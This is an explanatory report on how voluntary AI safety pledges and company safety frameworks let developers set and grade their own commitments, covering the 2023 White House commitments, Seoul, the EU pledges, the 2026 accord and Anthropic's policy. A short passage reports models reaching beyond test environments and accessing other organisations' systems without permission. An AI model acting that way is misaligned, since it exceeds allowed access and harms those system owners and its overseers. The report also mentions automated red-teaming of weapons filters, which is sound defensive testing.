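# Self-Assessed Commitment Levels in Voluntary AI Safety Pledges

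## What a self-assessed commitment level is

A voluntary AI safety pledge is a public promise by an AI developer to take precautions that no law requires, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, guarding it against theft, or holding it back from release. In some pledges every company accepts the same terms, while in others each company chooses from graded sets of terms, called commitment levels or tiers. The level a company publicly claims is its declared level. The level is self-assessed when the company also decides whether its own practice meets the requirements.

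Pledges of one sort or another have accumulated since 2023:

- July 2023: several companies made the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*.
- May 2024: sixteen organisations agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
- June 2026: a US executive order set up a voluntary scheme for early government access to new models, the subject of Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.
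- 29 September 2026: six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as a set of voluntary commitments.
- 9 November 2026: ten AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.
- 4 December 2026: several developers agreed on the Dumfries House Principles, the subject of LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King*.

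"We are at Level 2" can be a promise about the next model or a statement about current practice. A company can make the promise in good faith and later fail to keep it. The statement about current practice is already true or false when the company makes it, so an auditor with enough access could in principle check it immediately.

Accountability here means that outsiders can find out whether a company kept its promise and can penalise it if it did not. This is close to the account of the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, which Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, breaks into three requirements: outsiders can observe the conduct (information), a competent body can require the company to justify it (debate), and that body can impose consequences (judgment). Rost applied this test to six arrangements for governing AI. US regulation of AI medical devices meets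 all three requirements, since the regulator reviews evidence before a device reaches the market and can later order recalls or withdraw authorisation. Rost found that the voluntary commitments of leading AI laboratories meet none of them. Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's ratings, and the commitments in the sample predate the accord of September 2026.

### Three scales that share a word

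The word "level" causes confusion in AI policy because people use it for scales that measure different things. A commitment level describes how much a company promises to do. A risk level describes how dangerous a developer judges a model to be, and therefore which safeguards the model needs. An assurance level describes how thoroughly an outsider has examined a claim.

Risk levels are based mostly on what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines capability thresholds as "predefined model capabilities at which additional safety measures are deemed necessary". Capability is easier to measure than risk, but the same paper acknowledges that it is an imperfect stand-in, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared. Anthropic's "AI Safety Level 3" and OpenAI's "High capability", both of which appear in the *International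 AI Safety Report 2026*, are levels of this type. A company that releases a model at AI Safety Level 3 could not rule out a dangerous level of capability and applied stronger safeguards, though a newcomer might take the level for a good mark.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from limited to very high. A self-assessment does not reach even the lowest level because it involves no outside review.

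A company's position on one scale does not determine its position on the others. For example, it can promise a great deal, rate its model as harmless, and let no outsiders check it.

A self-interested company would also choose that combination. A high commitment level pleases customers, recruits and legislators, and requires little beyond the announcement as long as nobody verifies it. A high risk level means the developer has to build safeguards, such as the input and output filters that several developers added to new releases in 2025, and may have to postpone a launch while it does so. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, gives the economic reason a developer might skimp on this work: the harm from a failure would spread across large populations, while developers and users collect most of the rewards.

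Suppose that safeguards cost *c* and would prevent an expected harm of *h*. Society gains from them when *h* is greater than *c*, but a developer that would bear only a share *s* of the harm gains only when *s* × *h* is greater than *c*. For example, if the safeguards cost $10 million and the developer would bear a tenth of the harm, the developer gains only when the expected harm exceeds $100 million. If the expected harm is between $10 million and $100 million, a low self-assessed risk level saves the developer money at the public's expense.

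Companies do not always follow these incentives. OpenAI and Anthropic both applied their stricter safeguards in 2025 without definitive evidence that their models had crossed the relevant threshold, and both described the decision as a precaution. A high risk level may also have some commercial appeal, because it suggests the model is powerful. The incentive to assign a low grade is therefore a reason for outsiders to examine such grades closely, but it does not show that any particular one is wrong.

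### An invented scale

Real schemes are awkward to compare because they differ in wording and change often. The rest of this report therefore uses an invented three-level scale as its common example.

- **Level 1.** The company tests each new model for dangerous capabilities before release.
- **Level 2.** The company also publishes the results, and protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) to a stated standard.
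- **Level 3.** The company also delays release if it has not met that standard.

Each level includes everything below it, and all of the commitments have counterparts in real pledges. The 2023 White House commitments covered testing, published evaluations and the protection of unreleased weights, while the 2024 Seoul commitments included a promise to hold back a model if the company could not bring its risks below the company's own thresholds. Real pledges tend to be less specific than the invented one. The companies that signed in 2023 agreed to keep weights in an "appropriately secure environment", and honest people could disagree about whether a given data centre qualifies. Level 2 includes a stated standard so that companies have a definite requirement to meet.

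A Level 2 company that falls short of its security standard has broken its word but can still release the model on schedule, whereas a Level 3 company has to delay the release. The promise to delay adds little burden for a company that always meets the standard, but a heavy one for a company that often misses it, provided that somebody notices the miss.

The risk level can undo much of this. Suppose the security standard, sensibly, becomes stricter as the model becomes more dangerous. A company has declared Level 3, and the tests on its new model are ambiguous. If it grades the model as high-risk, its data centre fails the strict standard that applies, and the release is delayed by four months. If it grades the model as low-risk, the data centre already meets the ordinary standard, and the release goes ahead next week. Either way, the company can claim to have honoured Level 3. An outsider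 who knows only the declared level cannot tell these cases apart, and would need to know who graded the model and on what evidence.

### Four decisions in any scheme

Every scheme of this kind, real or invented, has to specify who writes the levels, who chooses one for a given company, who judges whether the company meets it, and what happens if it does not. Different parties can make these decisions, and much of the variation between schemes comes from who makes which one.

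Companies that write their own commitment levels can usually revise them. In the voluntary commitments that Rost examined, the laboratories defined the risks and chose the evaluation criteria. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments, and it gave no company more than a C+, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Not every revision weakens a commitment. Methods for testing models are still immature, and under the Seoul text, signatories may change their approach as long as they publish their reasons. But revisions make declarations hard to compare over time. If a company lowers the security standard in its own Level 2, staying at Level 2 commits it to less than before.

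A company normally chooses its own level and can also choose none. An outsider can take over part of that choice. Under the US executive order of June 2026, federal agencies are to build a classified benchmark that determines which models fall within the scheme, so a developer cannot exempt a model by grading it leniently. The developer still decides whether to take part, since participation is voluntary, according to Tom's Hardware.

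Self-assessment enters at the judging step, and it is not unique to voluntary pledges. The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, relies heavily on providers to assess their own high-risk systems. Rost notes that the Act requires an outside body only for biometric identification. The important difference is that the Act gives public authorities the legal power to order a non-compliant system off the market, although by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had designated both of the required national authorities.

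A commitment level may still be partly self-assessed when a pledge promises outside judgement. The accord of September 2026 includes an independent external auditor, but, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out, the text does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. If a company selects its own auditor and writes the criteria, the auditor may still catch careless or dishonest reporting but is poorly placed to object that the criteria are too weak.

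AI pledges omit the consequences of failure more often than any other part. These could include a correction, a lower declared level, expulsion from the scheme, a lost contract or a fine. The September accord contains no penalties. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the White House announced target dates for the signatories on 3 December 2026, including an external auditor by 31 December and a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. Dates help because anyone can see whether they have passed. When LaCasse covered the announcement in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, it was unknown what would happen to a company that missed one.

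There is a precedent for a deadline without follow-up. The companies at Seoul had promised to publish safety frameworks, meaning policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, in time for the next summit in Paris in February 2025. According to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, the Paris programme did not include any check on whether they had done so. Other pledges omit enforcement deliberately. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) explains that the Dumfries House Principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, so it would be odd to fault them for having no penalties.

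Giving a single decision to an outside party may not be enough to make a company accountable. If a government writes the security standard for Level 2 but the company still judges itself, outsiders know what the company's claim means but cannot tell whether it is true. If an independent auditor judges the company and publishes the result, but failure carries no penalty, outsiders learn the truth but can only criticize. Criticism may be enough where customers or investors care, because the company could lose business. Accountability, as defined above, requires both that outsiders can learn the facts and that failure has consequences for the company.

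### Accountability or signalling

A scheme that falls short of accountability might still be informative. Economists call an action a signal when outsiders infer from it something they cannot observe. The action is informative only if firms that lack that quality are less likely to take it. Declaring Level 3 would signal caution if careless developers tended to avoid it, perhaps because they expected to miss the security standard and feared the delay. If a careless developer can declare Level 3 as easily as a careful one, and then grade itself as compliant, the declaration improves the company's image without informing the public.

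Signalling and accountability can also reinforce each other. A company that announces Level 2 has told journalists, auditors and regulators which published results and which security standard to ask about, while a general promise to develop AI responsibly gives them much less to check. A level that begins as publicity may therefore become a claim that somebody can enforce, or the publicity may satisfy everyone and nobody ever checks. The question is whether self-assessed commitment levels create accountability, serve mainly as public signalling, or do both, and which of the four decisions someone outside the company must make before the answer changes.

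## Joint pledges in which each signatory chooses how much to promise

In a joint pledge, several companies accept one text, usually drafted by a government or an international body. Many pledges still leave each company a good deal of choice. A pledge may combine a short compulsory part with a list of optional commitments, or let each company set a term itself, such as the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Some pledges let a company sign one chapter and skip the others.

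None of the main joint AI pledges has a named scale, such as the invented Levels 1 to 3, on which developers rate their own commitment. A developer can promise more than its rivals, but outsiders have to work out its commitment level from the extras it accepted, the thresholds it set or the chapters it signed.

### Core promises and optional extras

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but many of its requirements apply only after a transitional period. The AI Pact is the European Commission's scheme for encouraging organisations to prepare early. Part of it is a set of voluntary pledges with no legal force, which work as follows:

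1. The Commission's AI Office drafted the text and revised it after comments from interested organisations.
2. Each signatory promises at least three things: to adopt an AI governance strategy, to identify which of its systems are likely to count as high-risk under the Act, and to teach its staff about AI.
3. The signatory can add further promises, for example on human oversight, risk mitigation or transparency about deepfakes.
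4. It lists the actions it is taking or planning, with a timetable.
5. Twelve months after the company publishes its commitments, the Commission invites it to report publicly on its progress.

Since the listed actions may already be under way, a company can sign the Pact without changing anything it does.

Pledges built from a list of extras are also harder to compare than pledges with ranked levels. If the extras are human oversight and deepfake labelling, nobody can say whether a company that took only oversight has promised more than a company that took only labelling. Ten extras would allow 1,024 possible pledges, and in about nine out of ten pairs of different pledges, neither would contain everything in the other. Counting the extras would produce a ranking, but only by treating them all as equally important.

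More than 230 organisations have signed the Pact. The Commission's list includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Porsche, Booking.com and Brittany Ferries, but not Anthropic, Meta or xAI. Signatories all make the same three core promises and can add others. Staff training and a register of high-risk systems may cover most of what a ferry operator can usefully do. OpenAI could do much more than the core promises require, because they don't include testing for dangerous capabilities or protecting model weights.

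In December 2025, the European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025) reported that all signatories had started internal processes to meet the three core commitments, and that more than half had gone beyond their commitments. The AI Office had received 105 reports, fewer than half the number of pledgers. The missing reports were not necessarily late, since companies that joined later had later deadlines, but the claim about "all signatories" covers many companies that had not yet reported. The reports received were the signatories' own accounts of their work, and the Commission did not describe any independent check of them.

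The wording of the results is also generous. A company can start an internal process without finishing it. The Commission counted human oversight, risk mitigation and transparency about AI-generated content among the measures that go beyond commitments, but its general page on the Pact describes them as additional commitments that companies have pledged. Some of the companies that "went beyond" may therefore have only chosen more items from the list, without necessarily delivering them.

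In their reports, signatories also told the Commission that they struggled to understand how the AI Act interacts with other laws and that they needed standards and guidance sooner. The Commission used this feedback in its proposals to simplify the Act. A company is probably more willing to admit that it finds a rule confusing when it does not risk a fine, so a pledge without penalties helps the people writing the rules. Such feedback gives customers little help, though, in judging whether a particular signatory did what it promised.

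### Thresholds that each company sets

Every signatory to the Seoul commitments of May 2024 promises to hold back a model whose risks it cannot bring below a threshold, but each company sets its own threshold. The threshold is the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and the text encourages companies to consult their home governments and other trusted parties about it.

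Suppose two companies that signed the Seoul commitments test whether their models help beginners carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. Without a model, 10% of the beginners succeed. With either company's model, 25% succeed. Company A has said that the risk becomes intolerable if its model more than doubles the success rate, so it has to add safeguards or hold the model back. Company B has set its threshold at a success rate of 50%, so it can release its model without further safeguards. Both companies would be keeping the commitments, despite responding differently to the same result. A company could even set a threshold that no foreseeable model would reach, in which case its promise to stop would barely restrict it.

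There were good reasons not to impose a single threshold in 2024. The policy analyst Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, points out that lawmakers find it hard to write good rules for harms that researchers have barely studied, especially when the safeguards are also new. He argues that voluntary practice can show which rules are workable before they become compulsory. The safety practices that airlines adopted through their industry associations, for example, later became a foundation for US federal regulation. The Seoul text did lead Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42 to publish safety frameworks around the Paris summit of February 2025.

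In this argument, flexible pledges are an experiment, which is useful only if others can see the results. If Company A finds that its threshold triggers too many false alarms, or Company B releases a model that turns out to be dangerous, a legislature can learn from this only if it hears about it. If it does, it can also compare the companies' different methods to see which worked better. But if the companies report only that they have complied, the legislature learns only that both thresholds can be met.

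Wildeford also doubts that AI developers have as much time as the airlines did. Aviation standards developed over decades, while AI capabilities can change greatly in two or three years. Ordinary industries also learn from failures. A 1911 dam collapse in Pennsylvania, for example, killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. But some of the AI failures that the Seoul commitments concern could be too large for anyone to learn from afterwards. There is also little to stop companies from withdrawing a voluntary promise. In early 2025, Google removed its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, though Wildeford allows that the change may have been justified.

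### Signing by chapter and answering a questionnaire

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets companies choose which chapters to sign. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to providers of the most capable models. When the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had announced that it would not sign.

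Outsiders can follow a choice among three chapters much more easily than a choice from a long list. They can see that xAI accepted the safety chapter but not the other two, and that its safety commitments have the same wording as OpenAI's. Leaving out those two chapters has a limited effect, because the AI Act imposes transparency and copyright duties whether or not a provider signs. A company that skips a chapter has to show in some other way that it complies.

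Signatories to the safety chapter still write their own criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, so two companies could sign it and hold their models to different standards, as Companies A and B did above. The main difference from Seoul is that a regulator can ask a company to justify its criteria.

Organisations that take part in the Hiroshima reporting framework do not choose a level of commitment. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and in February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a questionnaire on how organisations follow it. The questions cover subjects such as risk assessment, information security and the labelling of AI-generated content. Participants write their own answers, which the OECD publishes.

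A shared questionnaire makes it easier than free-form progress reports do to compare companies' answers and notice when one is evasive. But each company decides how much to say. One might write that it tests its models with outside experts, while another names the experts, describes the tests and admits what they found. The second answer is more informative but also gives critics more to criticize, so a cautious communications department might prefer the first. A short answer could therefore mean weak practice or merely a wish for privacy, and readers can't tell which from the questionnaire alone.

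### The same terms for everyone

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 offers no menu. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia all signed the same page of text, whose title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of it. Each company commits to four "layers", all of which apply at once:

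- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls are working as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
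- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outside body assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The last three layers all check the first, which is sensible because one group may notice a failure that another misses. But the text calls for "robust" controls without defining the word. A company with modest controls that work could pass every check and do better than a company whose models are safer but whose ambitious controls sometimes fail.

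The promise about hacking is more specific and responds to recent incidents. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments, including four in which Anthropic's models accessed other organisations' systems without permission. An outsider could recognise another such incident as a failure without relying on a company's definition of "robust".

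The target dates, which the companies agreed at a meeting with White House officials, also cover the internal controls, as CNA reported:

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
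| 31 January 2027 | Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance with the accord |

The board meeting is the softest of these commitments, since the companies only "will aim to" hold it. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The order of the deadlines is also a little odd, because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due. An auditor who starts early could help a company write better standards, but a company could equally wait to see what it can already meet before writing them. On 1 January it will be easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether the standards being audited are demanding.

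The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which might eventually replace each company's own idea of robust controls with a shared one. They acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. That would follow the path from voluntary practice to regulation that Wildeford describes. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

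#### Why companies might want identical terms

Uniform terms can help when a precaution benefits companies only if they all take it, a problem that flexible pledges leave unsolved. Suppose two rival developers each find that their security is inadequate and would take four months to fix, and each thinks the fix is worth $50 million to it. If one company delays its new model while the other goes ahead, the company that waits loses $200 million of business and ends up $150 million worse off. If both wait, each loses only $20 million and ends up $30 million better off.

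When two companies each choose their own level, neither has much reason to declare Level 3 first, because it would then have to wait whatever its rival did. Accepting Level 3 together reduces this problem but does not remove it, because each company would still gain by quietly releasing its own model while the other waited. Wildeford compares the competition between AI developers to this kind of prisoner's dilemma and concludes that voluntary commitments will probably have to become binding rules. A joint pledge could achieve some of what binding rules would if the companies could verify each other's conduct, but signing a common text does not enable them to do so.

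Identical terms also limit the text to what every signatory will accept. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly called for AI development to slow down. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued in September 2026 that safe deployment was each company's own responsibility and opposed a coordinated pause. Both men signed the Joint Commitment, which is about internal controls and includes no promise in any of its four layers to slow down or delay a release. Disagreement among the companies is a plausible explanation, but not the only one, since President Trump had also resisted new safety rules. Under a flexible pledge, Amodei could have declared Level 3 on his own, though he would have faced the $200 million problem.

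#### Principles without signatures

The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 are also the same for everyone, but it is less clear whether any company has promised to follow them. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that sent executives to the launch at Buckingham Palace. The companies helped to draft the ten principles, and the BBC reported that they had agreed to them. However, Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that no company has formally signed. It also cites royal sources as saying that the companies showed voluntary support by helping with the drafting and attending the reception.

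Some of the principles are specific. Decisions to kill or convict a person, or to deny someone care or liberty, must remain real human decisions. Developers and the organisations that deploy AI should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Others are closer to statements of political belief, such as the principle that technical power gives nobody a right to govern.

The principles include no reporting requirement, and because no company signs them, there is no list of companies that have accepted them. If a journalist found that an AI system was making final decisions about medical care, its developer could say that it supported the principles as a general aim but had never promised to meet them. The AI Pact is more useful to the journalist because companies sign it, although each chooses its own additional commitments.

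### How companies scored on the 2023 White House commitments

The best evidence on whether companies keep joint pledges comes from the eight commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023. The companies promised to test their models, publish reports on them, protect unreleased weights, and share information about risks. They also promised to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities, help people identify AI-generated content, support research on risks to society, and use AI to address major social problems.

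Seven companies signed the pledge in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The wording was largely the same for everyone, but the models it covered differed. The July text applied to models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. On a literal reading, a company that trailed the leaders could keep releasing models that the pledge did not cover. The September text applied to models more powerful than the company's own best model, so it covered a smaller developer's next flagship.

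Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and took each indicator word for word from the White House text. A company received one point for each indicator it had met, judging by evidence the company itself had published by 31 December 2024.

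The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies that had made promises with largely the same wording had therefore done very different amounts of visible work. Every company published information about what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

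Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and zeros for 11 of the 16. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores it describes fit the 17% in the abstract.) Eight companies also scored zero on rewarding outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for those scores, because a reward has to be publicized to attract many reports.

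The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed that September. (The individual scores printed for the September group average 42.9%, so one of them is probably a misprint.) Both groups had more than 15 months to publish anything, while Apple had only about five. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices fit the commitments better.

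Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, separates high scorers from low scorers better than the date of signing does. The Forum's six members had the six highest scores and averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Inflection, which signed in July 2023 but did not belong to the Forum, scored 36.7%. This fits the suggestion that the text suited large model developers from the start, and gives little support to the idea that signing early made a company more careful.

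#### What the scores can support

A zero on this scale means that Wang and colleagues did not find sufficient public evidence, not that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish. A company could guard its weights extremely well and still receive a zero if it said nothing about it. It might have good reason to stay silent, since a detailed description of its defences could help an attacker. But at least one company provided public evidence for each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

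Other features of the scoring made companies look better. The average for identifying AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or visual models received full marks. All 16 companies received a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had all joined the same government-run consortium. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The average of 53% therefore contains errors in both directions, and nobody knows whether they cancel out.

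Scoring the companies also showed how vague the commitments were. Two of the researchers independently judged every company on every indicator, making 480 judgements each. They disagreed on 117, or about a quarter, and settled the differences in discussion with the rest of the team. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording and to differences in how much detail the companies published. The researchers were outsiders with no stake in the result, but a company that assesses itself can resolve each doubtful case in its own favour without saying anything plainly false.

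The study also cannot show what the pledge caused, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of similar companies that did not sign. Without the commitments, OpenAI might have met 25 indicators, or it might have met ten. The scores are also old. Several companies published safety frameworks around the Paris summit, a few weeks after the study's cut-off, so its figures should not be used to describe a company's current practice.

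Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be more precise and publicly verifiable, for example through a report from each company after six months. They also recommend that the terms fit the company. Some of the 2023 signatories largely do not develop models, so a promise to protect model weights made little sense for them. This is a reason to vary the terms between companies, but policymakers could do that without letting companies choose their own. They could state which promises apply to model developers and which to companies that only use other developers' models. An AI Pact written this way would require OpenAI to go beyond the three core promises, while still allowing Brittany Ferries to make only those three.

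## Company safety frameworks in which the developer writes and grades its own commitments

Each company that signed the Seoul commitments writes its own safety framework. It usually also decides whether its models have become dangerous enough to need more safeguards, and whether its safeguards are good enough.

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online and logs its changes, so outsiders can compare what it promised with what it later reported. It rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, took effect on 8 July 2026.

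### How firmly Anthropic promises each thing

The policy has no numbered commitment levels, but Anthropic makes some of its promises much more firmly than others:

- **Promises that hold whatever rivals do.** Anthropic will keep at least its current protections, known as ASL-3, on models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. These include filters, vetting of trusted users and security controls. It will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them.
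- **Promises that depend on rivals.** In some circumstances, Anthropic will delay a model until it can show that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
- **Roadmap goals.** The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety projects with deadlines. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments" and undertakes to grade its own progress openly.
- **Recommendations for the whole industry.** These describe what Anthropic thinks every leading developer should do, such as protecting the most capable models from theft by very well-resourced attackers. Anthropic does not commit to following them alone.

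Anthropic's promises that depend on rivals apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay the model until it has contained the risk or lost its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match their safeguards, and delay its own model until it can.

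If one competitor is close behind and careless, neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. People worried about an AI race fear this situation most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic.

On the invented scale, the policy is roughly a Level 2 commitment that rises to Level 3 in two situations. Anthropic judges whether those situations exist, partly from what it knows about competitors' unreleased models. An outsider would find that judgement very hard to check.

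### One roadmap goal from announcement to verdict

The Roadmap shows self-grading in unusual detail, because Anthropic archives its former goals with its own verdicts on them. One goal from February 2026 was to choose and begin one to three "moonshot" security research projects by 1 April, and set further goals for each. Moonshots are unconventional projects to protect Anthropic's models against the world's best-resourced attackers.

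On 2 April, Anthropic (2026) announced in its log of policy updates that it had met this goal and another, which was to complete an internal report on its data retention policies. It had also begun two moonshot projects. One was a small mock-up of how its research would work under extreme security. The other was a method for proving that an output came from a particular set of model weights, which would help expose an attacker who had secretly altered the model.

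This was a modest achievement. A company can begin a project by assigning one engineer to it, and Anthropic had said in February that it was highly confident of completing this step. The replacement goals asked for more. By 15 May, Anthropic was to list the components that the mock-up needed and make a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. By 30 September, it was to have a prototype of the method for checking outputs. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the archive, records what happened next:

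| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic announced | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | It would begin one to three projects by 1 April | The wording and the deadline |
| 2 April | It had begun two projects | That it named two projects, but not how much work had started |
| 5 May | The list and cost analysis would be due on 30 September, not 15 May | That the deadline had moved and why Anthropic said it had, but not whether the work was already late |
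| 19 October | It had "broadly achieved" both goals | Which omissions Anthropic admitted, but not the list or the prototypes |

Anthropic explained the delay in May by saying that the people involved would do more good working on general security improvements. That may well be true. Announcing the change ten days before the deadline was better than staying silent until afterwards, but outsiders could not tell whether the company would have met the original date.

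The October verdict is also hard to assess. The goal for the mock-up required only a list and a preliminary analysis. Anthropic reported that it had gone considerably further by building prototype environments and beginning to put the necessary controls into production. But its description of the project had included physical security controls, and it admitted that it had not focused on those. Anthropic was grading its own work, which might be judged either to have exceeded the goal or to have left the project incomplete.

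A goal that comes with a test is easier to assess. Anthropic also promised to build an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that would work at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find such flaws through its bug bounty. In October, it reported that its automated system had been tested on eight questions against three generations of filters, and that it beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. An auditor with access to the submissions could check that result, but the public has only Anthropic's summary so far. The company has promised a fuller account later.

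Anthropic also reported less flattering results. It retired a goal, due on 1 October, about keeping its models in line with its published principles, and admitted that it had tested its arguments about the models' behaviour less extensively than intended. It had also stopped routinely running a new check on training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Outsiders can't tell whether the check was redundant or too weak to find anything, but they can ask because Anthropic disclosed the change.

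### The trust that can call in a reviewer

Anthropic's management shares control over who examines its Risk Reports with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects some of the company's directors. In April 2026, the Trust gained the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic chooses. It also receives regular briefings.

Version 3.0 required an external review only if a report covered a highly capable model and Anthropic had redacted so much of the report that readers could not assess its conclusions. The Trust can now ask for a review before a model reaches that capability threshold. It can also declare a report significantly redacted, which meets one of the two conditions for a compulsory review.

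Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. This extra check is sensible because a company under competitive pressure might find that argument attractive.

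These powers take some of the judging away from management, but a review that the Trust requests can be kept private, and under Anthropic's policy an unfavourable review does not automatically stop a release. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, which cannot veto them.

### From a promise to pause to conditional promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. This commitment went further than Level 3 on the invented scale because it covered training as well as release.

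But Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the original policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic broadened this exception in the second version so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then press the US government to regulate the risk.

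Both policies depend on what rivals do, but version 3 reversed the default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if others were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if others are careful or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic has poor evidence about its rivals, because it is now free to continue where the old policy would have kept its promise to pause in place.

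Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Williams and Freund report a further argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

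Critics consider the change a retreat. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. He complained that the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides what counts as one. Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objected that version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic cannot provide enough assurance about the risks.

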